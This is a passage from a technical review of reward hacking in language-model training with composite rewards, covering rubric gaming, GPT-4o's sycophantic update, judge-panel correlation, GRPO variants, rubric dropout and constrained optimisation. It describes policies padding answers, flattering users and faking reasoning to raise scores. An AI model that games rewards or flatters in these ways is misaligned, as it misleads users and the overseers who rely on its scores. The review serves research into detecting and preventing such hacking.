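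Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics left too much out. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% depended on whether it was true or free of unwanted content. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include, but they can hardly list every way it could be misleading or long-winded. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and they ran each configuration only once.

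*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the fall in appropriateness to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for failing some criteria by meeting others. To test this, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion but grouped the criteria, so that an answer got credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.9. Since the criteria were the same, the way the reward combined them must have caused part of the fall.

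But in another experiment in the same paper, the researchers kept the sum and instead added one criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose almost as much, to 34.2. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues, although the test is generous because the added criterion closely resembles the physicians' criteria. Adding the criterion to a refined version of the grouping brought appropriateness to 43.1, still 11 points below the untrained model.

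Both explanations are therefore partly right, and they correspond to compensation and common error in the ticket example. If an answer omits an urgent referral that the rubric asks for, it fails a listed criterion, and a different rule for combining the criteria could use that failure. No such rule can help when an answer recommends a needless high-risk test, because the answer fails no listed criterion. The balance between the two explanations also varies by subject, and in science, grouping the original criteria recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

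### Where quality did not fall

The same researchers trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing, and graded all four domains on general criteria such as answering the main request first and avoiding padding. They also extended the test described earlier, in which they edited an untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. In one edit, they named a checklist item without discussing it. In another, they added correct, relevant but unrequested material.

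| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Reward for added material | Change in appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

The test is easy to run because it needs no training, and it correctly identified medicine as the domain where empty additions raise the reward most. It did not predict the result for writing. Added material raised the reward about as much there as in dialogue, yet writing improved, and two judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's texts. The researchers have no firm explanation. An edit test can show which changes raise the reward, but not whether the policy will make them or how much harm they would cause.

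On science, one judge preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, while the other preferred the untrained model in about 90% of the comparisons where it picked a winner. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges apparently valued completeness differently. Whether this change counts as reward hacking or an acceptable trade-off depends on what the designers wanted.

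*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* also reports two milder cases. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on correctness and citation quality, citations improved on both test sets, but correctness rose from 52.1 to 58.8 on one set and fell from 22.2 to 18.0 on the other. When it trained on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, all three rose, and their average went from 57.9 to 78.9. These three scores were highly correlated, so the policy could gain little by neglecting one of them. However, a single reward model supplied all three and also graded the test answers, so exploiting an error common to the three scores would have raised the test results too.

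### The GPT-4o update

A deployed product has had a similar problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

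Suppose a policy is trained on a weighted sum of a main signal and user ratings. A candid answer scores 0.10 higher on the main signal, and a flattering answer scores 0.15 higher on user ratings. The flattering answer has the higher total once the weight on user ratings is more than two thirds of the weight on the main signal, even if the main signal is unchanged.

OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. None of its pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. The user trial was also a poor check on the new signal because it too relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate agreeable answers higher, those answers score well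 in both the trial and training.

The account is OpenAI's own early assessment and gives no weights or measurements. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The account is therefore good evidence that ordinary testing can miss problems with a new signal, but weaker evidence that the signal caused the problem here. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block releases over such behaviour even when user trials look good.

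### What to record during training

In the mathematics run, a plot of the composite score showed only improvement, while a plot of accuracy would have revealed the problem within five steps. Recording each signal separately takes almost no extra work, because the training process already computes them all. Recording combinations of signals also helps. If accuracy and format both average 0.5, the same half of the answers may satisfy both, or every answer may satisfy exactly one. In the mathematics run, the researchers tracked the share of answers that were wrong but had good format and length, which measures the shortcut directly.

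Tracking each score separately does not expose reward hacking when the scores share an error. Suppose the support desk's policy moves from its reference behaviour to grouping tickets by shared wording. Average cohesion rises from 0.81 to 0.85, alignment from 0.78 to 0.80 and size from 0.73 to 1.00, while true quality falls from 0.61 to 0.17. The desk could detect the fall only by using the sample it sorted by hand.

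A held-out measure should also be a different kind of measure from the reward. In the medical experiment, coverage was scored on criteria that never appeared in training, and it still rose as the answers got worse. The medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a strong judge also improved on HealthBench, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model. About three quarters of HealthBench's weight rewards answers for including content, so it shares much of the training rubrics' bias. A blind comparison with the starting model, in which the judge sees no rubric, would be more informative.

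The measure has to be taken often enough, and on enough questions, to detect a fall. Some of Verma's evaluations used 36 questions. At that size, an accuracy of 27% has a standard error of about 7 points, as large as the fall Verma reported. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 points. *Rubric Dropout* graded the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. This was affordable only because the stronger judge never graded the training answers. A constant bias in either judge would shift its whole curve of scores up or down, so a widening gap is better evidence of hacking than a large gap. The stronger judge's errors could still change as the policy changes, so people should read some of the answers too.

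Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a diagnostic that needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and compute how probable each answer is with and without the rubric in the prompt. The self-internalisation gap is the average of

log π(answer | prompt) − log π(answer | prompt, rubric),

divided by the answer's length in tokens. It is negative on average and approaches zero as the policy learns to write unprompted what it would write with the rubric in view. In their four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising well past that point. But the gap treats the policy's own attempt to follow the rubric as the ideal, so it cannot reveal what the rubric omits. With the strong judge it kept improving to the end of training, even in the medical run where judges without the rubric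 preferred the original model.

Teams that kept only answers and total scores can still look for hacking afterwards. Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the logs of the six hacked CHERRL runs without the separate scores. The agent compared early and late answers, guessed what had changed, and searched for the step where the change began. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average and 82 at worst. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Because all six runs contained hacking, the test does not show how often the agent would raise false alarms.

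## Does it help to add, rebalance or randomly drop signals?

Adding signals is the most obvious remedy, because independent mistakes partly cancel in an average. Suppose k signals each have error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Adding signals shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρσ². With ρ = 0, ten signals cut the variance to a tenth of σ². With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, three signals cut it to 0.67, and a hundred cut it only to 0.505.

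Language-model judges share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.18 independent judges. A panel of unlimited size with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten other judges are worth 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agree.

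Adding a model from another family to a panel of judges helps more than adding a new prompt for a model already on it, because judges from the same family make more similar errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. The panel's 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still beat every individual judge.

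### When signals differ, and when training changes them

The formula applies to signals that all measure the same quantity, each with some error, such as several judges or an ensemble of reward models. The support desk's signals measure different things, so a cohesion of 0.70 and a size score of 1.00 can both be accurate for the correct grouping. Averaging in more scores of this kind does not bring the total closer to true quality.

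An extra signal can make matters worse. If the desk adds a second text-similarity score that gives the same values as cohesion, the lead of the shared-wording grouping over the correct one grows from 0.08 to 0.10. A fourth signal with equal weight reverses the order only if it scores the correct grouping more than 0.25 above the shared-wording one, and for that it has to contain information that the other three lack.

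Even when judges do measure the same thing, the measured correlation between their errors applies only to the outputs it was measured on. Suppose judges make independent errors with variance 1 on ordinary answers, but a certain trick adds 3 points to every judge's score. If 1% of the reference policy's answers use the trick, the measured correlation is only about 0.08, so averaging a hundred judges appears to remove most of the error. Training then favours the trick, because almost no other error raises the average. Once every answer uses the trick, the average is 3 points too high, however many judges there are.

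An image-generation experiment suggests that adding signals can help, depending on which ones are added. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a model only on CLIP, a score for how well an image matches its text prompt. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.3%, while two scores that predict human preferences had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. If the reward had included either of those two, its fall would have counted against the change. A third score, ICT, rose by 6.2%, although it predicts human choices about as well as the more accurate of the two that fell. A signal's accuracy on existing images is therefore a poor guide to whether it will fall during a particular hack.

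Ba and colleagues conclude that combining reward models only partly suppresses hacking. When a monitoring model detects early signs of collapse in the images, their method drops the weak reward model responsible and returns training to an earlier checkpoint.

### Penalties for known hacks

Designers who have already seen a hack can add a signal that detects it. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for multiple-choice medical questions. The policy had to reason inside one pair of tags and give its answer inside another. Two hacks were already known, stating the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning and writing the reasoning outside its section. The new reward was

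R = 1.0 · correctness − 0.5 · leaked answer − 0.3 · misplaced text.

The correctness term is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 when both are wrong. A program detects leaked answers by comparing the reasoning with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, it becomes the penalty. The last term is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning section.

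The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 from the same dataset and 200 from another:

| Model and test set | Hacking rate without penalties | With penalties | Accuracy without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same dataset | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Qwen, new dataset | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Llama, same dataset | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
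| Llama, new dataset | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen, but on the new dataset Llama got slightly worse on both measures. With test sets this small, the differences for Llama may be noise.

A larger problem is that the same detectors set the penalties and measure the hacking rate. Suppose the policy learns to restate the patient's symptoms at length and then guess. The restatement is in the right place and does not resemble a stock phrase, so the detectors neither penalise the answer nor count it as hacking. The falling rate shows that the two listed behaviours became rarer, but the policy may have replaced them with others. Tarek and Beheshti also asked 15 people to compare answers from the penalised Llama model and the untrained model. They mostly preferred the penalised model, but because the other model was untrained, this is little evidence about the effect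 of the penalties themselves.

A penalty works better when its detector covers every form of the hack. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. After training with GRPO, 68.7% of the outputs were not in Chinese, up from 14.7%. A large penalty for any output that a language detector classed as non-Chinese cut this to 1.2%. A separate judge preferred the trained model to the original in 33.2% of comparisons without the penalty and 71.5% with it. An output that is not in Chinese is easy to recognise whatever else it contains, whereas medical reasoning can be faked in many ways.

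### Putting signals on a common scale

Signals that vary more have more influence on training, even when the weights are equal, because GRPO adds the signals before standardising the total. Ichihara and colleagues show that, for large groups and uncorrelated signals, the correlation between signal i and the advantage is σi/σ, where σi is the standard deviation of the signal and σ that of the total. If two signals have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has little influence on training.

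Their method, MO-GRPO, standardises each signal within the group before adding:

A = Σi (ri − mean of ri) / (standard deviation of ri).

If the k signals are uncorrelated, each then has the same correlation with the advantage, 1/√k. Changing a signal's units no longer matters, so the desk could record size from 0 to 10 without giving it ten times the influence.

A Llama model trained with plain GRPO to translate into Japanese sometimes wrote easy English instead, which scored 0.99 for readability in one example. Its average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its average accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. With MO-GRPO, readability averaged 0.69 and accuracy 0.66, and a separate judge preferred its translations to the original model's in 68.8% of comparisons, against 35.6% for plain GRPO. Fixing each signal's scale in advance from sample data worked almost as well, so most of the benefit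 seems to come from simply having reasonable scales.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also starts by standardising each signal separately, but for a different reason. Suppose a group has two answers and two signals that are each 0 or 1. If one answer scores 0 on both signals and the other scores 1 on only one of them, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second answer scores 1 on both. Standardising the signals separately before adding them doubles the advantages in the second case to −1.41 and +1.41. GDPO then standardises the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding signals does not make the updates larger.

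GDPO also makes small weights more meaningful, because it standardises each signal before multiplying it by its weight. In a group of eight wrong answers, four of them short, a brevity weight of 0.1 produces advantages of ±0.1 before the batch step, whereas plain GRPO produces ±1. Prompts with some correct answers therefore keep most of the influence on training.

In practice, adjusting the weights still gave Liu and colleagues little control. They trained a model on mathematics with rewards for correctness and for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers exceeded the limit, and only cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect. With either method, a smaller model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness initially fell.

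GDPO usually beat GRPO in the reported tests, but it did not always keep the main signal from falling. On the AIME competition problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 63.7% before training, 54.6% after GRPO and 56.9% after GDPO. The share of overlong answers fell from 71.3% to 2.5% with GRPO and 0.1% with GDPO, so a team that badly needs short answers might accept the lower score. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation did not work as an alternative to GDPO in a tool-calling task, where a model trained that way never learned the required format.

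### When equal influence is the wrong goal

Standardising each signal is itself a choice of weights. The four ticket groupings, treated as one GRPO group, show how badly this can turn out:

| Grouping | Advantage, standardised sum | Advantage, signals standardised separately | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grouping | −0.25 | −2.11 | 1.00 |
| Twelve single tickets | −1.52 | +1.18 | 0 |
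| One group of ten and two single tickets | +0.76 | +0.23 | 0.38 |
| Groups by shared wording | +1.02 | +0.69 | 0.17 |

Standardising each signal separately moves the single tickets from last place to first. Size is the only signal that counts against them, and it varies most in this group, with a standard deviation of 0.32 against 0.11 for cohesion and 0.07 for alignment. Standardisation therefore cuts its share of the total weight from a third to about 12%. A signal's large spread may come from its units, but it may also reflect a real difference.

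The opposite problem arises when a signal hardly varies, because standardising magnifies small differences. If seven answers score 1.00 on format and the eighth scores 0.99, standardising gives the eighth −2.65 on format, the same as if it had scored 0. In a related result for GRPO with a single reward, *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that noise in the update grows as the spread of rewards within a group shrinks. Standardising signals separately means that any of them can add noise in this way.

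Secondary signals that correlate with each other can also influence the advantage more than the main signal does. Suppose a reward gives equal weight to correctness, the main signal, and to four secondary signals, which have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and none with correctness. Ichihara and colleagues' formula then gives a correlation with the advantage of 0.30 for correctness and 0.75 for each secondary signal.

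This may be what happened to the search agent that Verma trained on five signals. He tried four versions of separate standardisation, and none beat his earlier single total, which tied the secondary rewards to correctness. (His method is also called GDPO but differs from Liu and colleagues' method.) Verma thinks the correctness signal became diluted and correlated signals produced contradictory updates. Dilution is the more convincing explanation, because positively correlated signals mostly favour the same answers. The runs are weak evidence, though, because one became unstable and another ran out of memory.

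In a better-documented test, GDPO avoided most, but not all, of the accuracy loss seen with GRPO. In the mathematics experiments of *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, training with the same fixed weights cut the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 55.9% to 37.5% under GRPO and to 52.5% under GDPO.

### Weights that follow progress

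The same mathematics paper proposes changing the weights during training, a method it calls Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection. For each signal i, a program keeps a running mean μi, a running standard deviation σi and the latest change in the mean, Δi. It then computes three factors:

- Shortfall is softplus(5(μ̄ − μi)), where μ̄ is the average of the running means. It is large for a signal that lags behind the others.
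- Volatility is 1 + σi/μi, which is large for an unstable signal.
- Progress is softplus(−5Δi), which is larger for a signal that has stalled or is falling than for one that is improving.

Here softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that is always positive. Each signal's weight is proportional to the product of its three factors, and the weights always average 1.

In the run that collapsed, accuracy was 0.09 at step 40, while format and length averaged about 0.94. The shortfall factor alone would then give accuracy a weight of about 2.6 and the other two about 0.2 each. A correct answer with bad format and length would earn 2.6, and a short, well-formatted wrong answer would earn 0.4. But the reweighting has to happen early, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the lower weights in any group without a correct answer.

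The researchers updated the weights at every step, and accuracy improved on the untrained model:

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Accuracy on AIME rose from 26.0% to 32.0%, but format and length got considerably worse. Anyone who judged the runs by the equal-weight mean would pick the wrong one.

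Fixed weights that counted accuracy twice as heavily as each of the other signals gave 45.9%, while adaptive weights that started from the same ratio gave 57.4%. An older method that also favours low-scoring signals reached only 43.5%, so the details of the rule matter too. In the citation experiments, adaptive weights improved both correctness and citation quality over fixed weights.

The method gives more weight to every lagging signal. This was appropriate for accuracy in mathematics, which a program can check against the right answer. If the lagging signal comes from a flawed judge, the extra weight directs training towards the judge's flaws. A judge also gets extra weight if its scores are erratic. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not validate the rewards. The method also cannot help the support desk, where groups based on shared wording score at least as well as the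 correct grouping under any weights, fixed or changing.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of the rubric's criteria at each training step, usually 30% or 50%, and computes the reward from the rest. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns credit only at the steps that keep that criterion.

All answers to the same prompt must be scored with the same random selection of criteria, or mask. GRPO compares these answers with each other, so with separate masks an answer could score higher just because its criteria were easier. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

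Randomly dropping criteria makes the reward noisier but does not change what it favours on average. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an answer's expected advantage is its full-rubric value times the share of criteria kept. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points, one through a single heavy criterion and the other through four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of staying, both leads average 2 points. The first lead is always 4 or 0, while the second has a standard deviation of 1 and disappears only one time in sixteen. Learning from the first answer should therefore be slower, though the researchers offer this only as intuition. Because the average incentive remains, dropout would probably delay hacking more than prevent it.

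The two judges in the regular checks described earlier were GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company. Both graded the policy's answers to questions from a different dataset. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked and then declined while the training judge's kept climbing. Dropout softened the decline for the 8-billion-parameter model:

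| Rubrics | Criteria dropped | Stronger judge's peak score | Its average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medical | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The largest gain from dropout was 7.0 points, on science with half the criteria dropped. Even in that run, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points in the run without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak, near step 200, would have given a better policy than training with dropout to step 600. Dropout is therefore most useful to teams that can't afford regular checks with a stronger judge and don't know when to stop.

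Dropping too many criteria removes the benefit. At a 60% drop rate, the late medical score was half a point below the untreated run, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. The researchers also tried the opposite, giving more weight to criteria on which the answers to a prompt differed most. This scored 27.0% on medicine, worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, possibly because answers also differ widely on a criterion the policy is just learning to exploit.

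Many rubrics state the same requirement several times. One medical rubric, on a common elbow injury in small children, has four criteria about why the injury becomes rarer with age, including one that requires the exact words "ligament laxity". If three criteria express one requirement and ordinary dropout removes each independently with 50% probability, the requirement disappears only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. In six comparisons across two subjects and three model sizes, block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout.

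Differences of that size may be partly chance, because the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model on medicine, where they ran each method twice. Ordinary dropout scored 26.2% and 23.1%, and block dropout scored 25.1% and 25.9%. Block dropout's reported advantage of 2.8 points comes from the later runs, and in the earlier runs it was 1.1 points worse. The two runs of ordinary dropout also differ by 3.1 points, which is more than dropout gained on medicine at any model size, so the science results are much stronger evidence that dropout works than the medicine results.

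## Do constraints prevent the hacking?

Unlike a weight, a constraint sets a limit that training should respect whatever the gain elsewhere. Work on composite rewards uses four kinds:

- A floor requires the average of a signal to reach a minimum.
- A ceiling keeps the average of a signal below a maximum, usually its proxy point.
- A distance limit keeps the policy close to the reference policy.
- A baseline requirement makes the policy do at least as well on the task as some other policy.

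Floors address compensation, but the support desk's groupings showed that they do not address common error. Ceilings and distance limits can help with common error because they reduce the reward for moving towards unusual outputs, though they do not identify which outputs are bad.

### How a threshold becomes a weight

Let J0(π) be the average of a main reward under policy π, and let J1(π) to JN(π) be the averages of other signals with floors θ1 to θN. The constrained problem is to

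maximise J0(π) subject to Ji(π) ≥ θi for every i.

The usual method adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier μi that cannot be negative. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, μ) = J0(π) + Σi μi (Ji(π) − θi)

Training changes the policy to raise L and the multipliers to lower it. In the version for GRPO given in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), every multiplier starts at zero, and after each batch

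μi ← max(0, μi + η(θi − Ji(π))),

where η is a step size. If a signal averages 0.60 against a floor of 0.70 and η is 0.1, its multiplier rises by 0.01. For a ceiling, the signs are reversed. While the multipliers stay fixed, the thresholds do not affect which policy is best, so the policy simply maximises J0 + Σ μi Ji. This is a weighted sum again, except that designers choose the thresholds and training adjusts the weights.

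Suppose the support desk rewards cohesion plus alignment, with a floor of 0.70 on the average size score, and the policy produces only correct groupings and single tickets. The correct grouping has a reward of 1.40 and a size score of 1.00, while single tickets have a reward of 1.90 and a size score of 0.25. Single tickets score higher overall when the multiplier on the size score is below 0.67, and the correct grouping scores higher when it is above that. The best policy that meets the floor produces correct groupings 60% of the time and useless single tickets the other 40%, for an average size score of exactly 0.70.

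### Stopping at the proxy point

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* as the first study of over-optimisation in composite reward models. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two scores as reward signals. METEOR measures how much the generated line overlaps with the real one in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score measures whether both lines do the same thing, such as asking a question or giving information.

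To find the individual proxy points, they trained policies on one signal at a time, without a KL penalty, and recorded where the evaluation score peaked. To find the joint proxy points, they fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both signals and took its highest point. The joint points differed from the individual ones because the signals are correlated, so raising one changes the other.

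They then compared five methods:

| Method | What it maximises | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of the signals | Limit on KL divergence |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of the signals to their proxy points, with fixed weights | None |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the initial model | Floor at each proxy point |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the signals | Ceiling at each proxy point, limit on KL divergence |
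| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the initial model | Each signal equal to its proxy point |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO performed best. Both treat the signals as targets to reach and otherwise stay as close as possible to the initial model. ξ-PPO did slightly better, perhaps because the intent score drifted past its proxy point under μ-PPO. All-PPO, the method with ceilings, did less well, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the fixed-weight methods used the best settings from ten trial runs, the same number needed to find the proxy points.

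The thresholds had to be accurate. With thresholds 10% lower, ξ-PPO improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower score. With thresholds 10% higher, it pushed the signals past the point where they were useful and also did worse. The joint proxy points worked better than the single ones.

The evaluation score is a weak substitute for human judgement. It averages several automatic measures of wording and diversity, so a fluent, varied reply could score well and still make no sense in the conversation. The same score also determined the thresholds, so the experiment shows that constraints can use knowledge of where a measure peaks, but not that people would prefer the results. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every method they tried needs some access to the true objective. One variant reduced the computation needed by adjusting the thresholds during a single run, using occasional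 evaluations, although it sometimes settled on a local peak. The search was also fairly easy because it involved only two signals and a narrow range of workable thresholds.

### Capping the ticket scores

The desk could also use ceilings. Suppose staff find that correct groupings in their hand-sorted sample score 0.70 on both cohesion and alignment, and decide that neither should count for more than 0.70.

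| Grouping | Original composite | Capped composite | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grouping | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Twelve single tickets | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0 |
| One group of ten and two single tickets | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Groups by shared wording | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

The cap gives the correct grouping and the two bad ones the same score, so their relative probabilities depend only on the reference policy. A policy that exactly maximises the capped composite minus a KL penalty keeps the reference policy's odds of 60 to 2 to 2. It produces the correct grouping about 94% of the time and has a true quality of 0.95, whether β is 0.04 or 0.02. Without the cap, true quality would be 0.73 at β = 0.04 and 0.42 at β = 0.02.

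The cap's protection depends on a good reference policy. If the reference policy grouped by shared wording 60% of the time and correctly 2% of the time, the cap would preserve those odds, and true quality would be about 0.20.

The level of the cap also matters. At 0.75, the bad groupings score 0.83 and the incentive to produce them returns. At 0.60, the three groupings still tie, but so does any worse grouping that reaches 0.60 on both signals. One cap may not suit every set of tickets. If the correct grouping of another set has a cohesion of 0.60, a bad grouping can still score 0.10 higher on cohesion under a cap of 0.70.

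Capping each output is also stricter than Moskovitz and colleagues' cap on the average. With an average cap of 0.70, the policy could still group by shared wording half the time, with a cohesion of 0.85, if its other groupings scored 0.55.

### A steady score with changing quality

A later test suggests that holding a score at its threshold is not enough to prevent over-optimisation. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied Moskovitz and colleagues' method to a 7-billion-parameter language model with one learned reward model. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. The constraint kept the training reward near its threshold, but the larger model's score kept changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that the training reward alone may not show when over-optimisation begins.

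This is unsurprising, because very different policies can have the same average score. For example, the correct grouping and the grouping by shared wording have the same capped composite, so a policy could drift from one to the other without changing its score. Dai and colleagues used a single reward model and were comparing the method with their own, so they did not directly test constraints on a composite.

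Their alternative restricts the policy to text that the reward model can judge accurately. The reward model agreed with the larger model on 75.9% of comparisons that involved only familiar kinds of text, but on only 58.1% when answers contained tokens that its training data would not have contained in that position. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the reward model to predict the next token in its own training data, and gave the lowest possible value to any token that this prediction ruled out. The larger model gave the resulting policies the highest scores at all three reward model sizes. These policies could also move further from the initial policy than policies with a KL penalty before quality suffered. But the method assumes that the reward model is accurate on familiar text, so it would not help if groups by shared wording were common in the training data and the reward model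 scored them highly.

### Multipliers in GRPO

GRPO distorts multipliers as it does fixed weights. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the effective weight on constraint k is

μk · σk / σ,

where σk is the standard deviation of that constraint's signal within the group and σ is that of the total. Suppose the main reward has a standard deviation of 0.05 and a constraint signal 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. With multipliers of 0.9 on the main reward and 0.1 on the constraint, the effective weights are 0.67 and 0.74. The constraint still has more influence, although its multiplier is only a ninth as large. Changing one multiplier also changes σ, and with it the effective weight of everything else.

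Their remedy is to standardise each signal separately, as GDPO does, and then apply the multipliers. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal and could step on lava, or let its battery run low, no more than 1% of the time. When the signals were added before standardisation, violations fell almost to zero and stayed there even though the multipliers were small, and results varied more between runs. With separate standardisation, the agent used the 1% allowance.

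Girgis and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan routes for a car. The constraints required it to avoid collisions it would be to blame for, stay on the drivable area and follow the driving direction 99% of the time each. The combined score below is zero for any scene with a serious violation, and otherwise averages measures such as progress and comfort:

| Training | Stays on drivable area | Progress | Combined score |
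|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal fixed weights, signals added first | 0.625 | 0.968 | 0.445 |
| Constraints, signals added first | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Constraints, signals standardised separately | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

With fixed weights, the car made more progress and left the drivable area far more often. Constraints reversed this, but even the best version left the drivable area in about 7% of these difficult test scenes, not the 1% the designers had asked for. Rewarding the combined score directly gave only 0.612, probably because a single violation reduces the reward to zero, however well the policy did otherwise. An older constrained method based on PPO reached 0.737 and did slightly better than the new method on a second set of scenes. The constraints therefore seem to matter more than the training algorithm.

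The team also tried school mathematics problems, with brevity as the main reward and floors on correctness, format and whether the answer was a whole number. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% correctly, against 76.8% with GDPO and 73.1% with constraints but with the signals added together first. Its answers were about twice as long as GDPO's. A floor can therefore protect correctness when brevity is the easier goal, but it may not do so on harder problems. Li and colleagues, whose gating method a later section covers, tested a Lagrangian rule adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues. Training with it collapsed on difficult mathematics, and the model solved 22% of problems within four attempts, against 63% when training rewarded correctness alone.

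One possible reason is that the correctness signal has no effect in groups where every answer is wrong, however large the multiplier. The multiplier may also react too late. With a floor of 0.25 on accuracy, a step size of 0.1 and a multiplier that started at zero, the multiplier would have risen by less than 0.08 during the five-step collapse in the earlier mathematics run. A larger step size makes the multiplier react faster but makes the weights less stable.

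### A baseline on the task itself

Robot training often combines a task reward, such as whether the robot opened a cabinet, with a heuristic reward that gives more frequent guidance, for example by rewarding it for moving closer to the handle. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, propose a method called HEPO for this case. If J is the average task reward and H the average heuristic reward, the problem is to

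maximise J(π) + H(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H),

where π_H is a policy trained on the heuristic reward alone. With a multiplier α, the policy maximises (1 + α)J(π) + H(π). When the policy does worse on the task than π_H, α rises and the task reward counts for more. When it does better, α falls and the heuristic reward regains influence.

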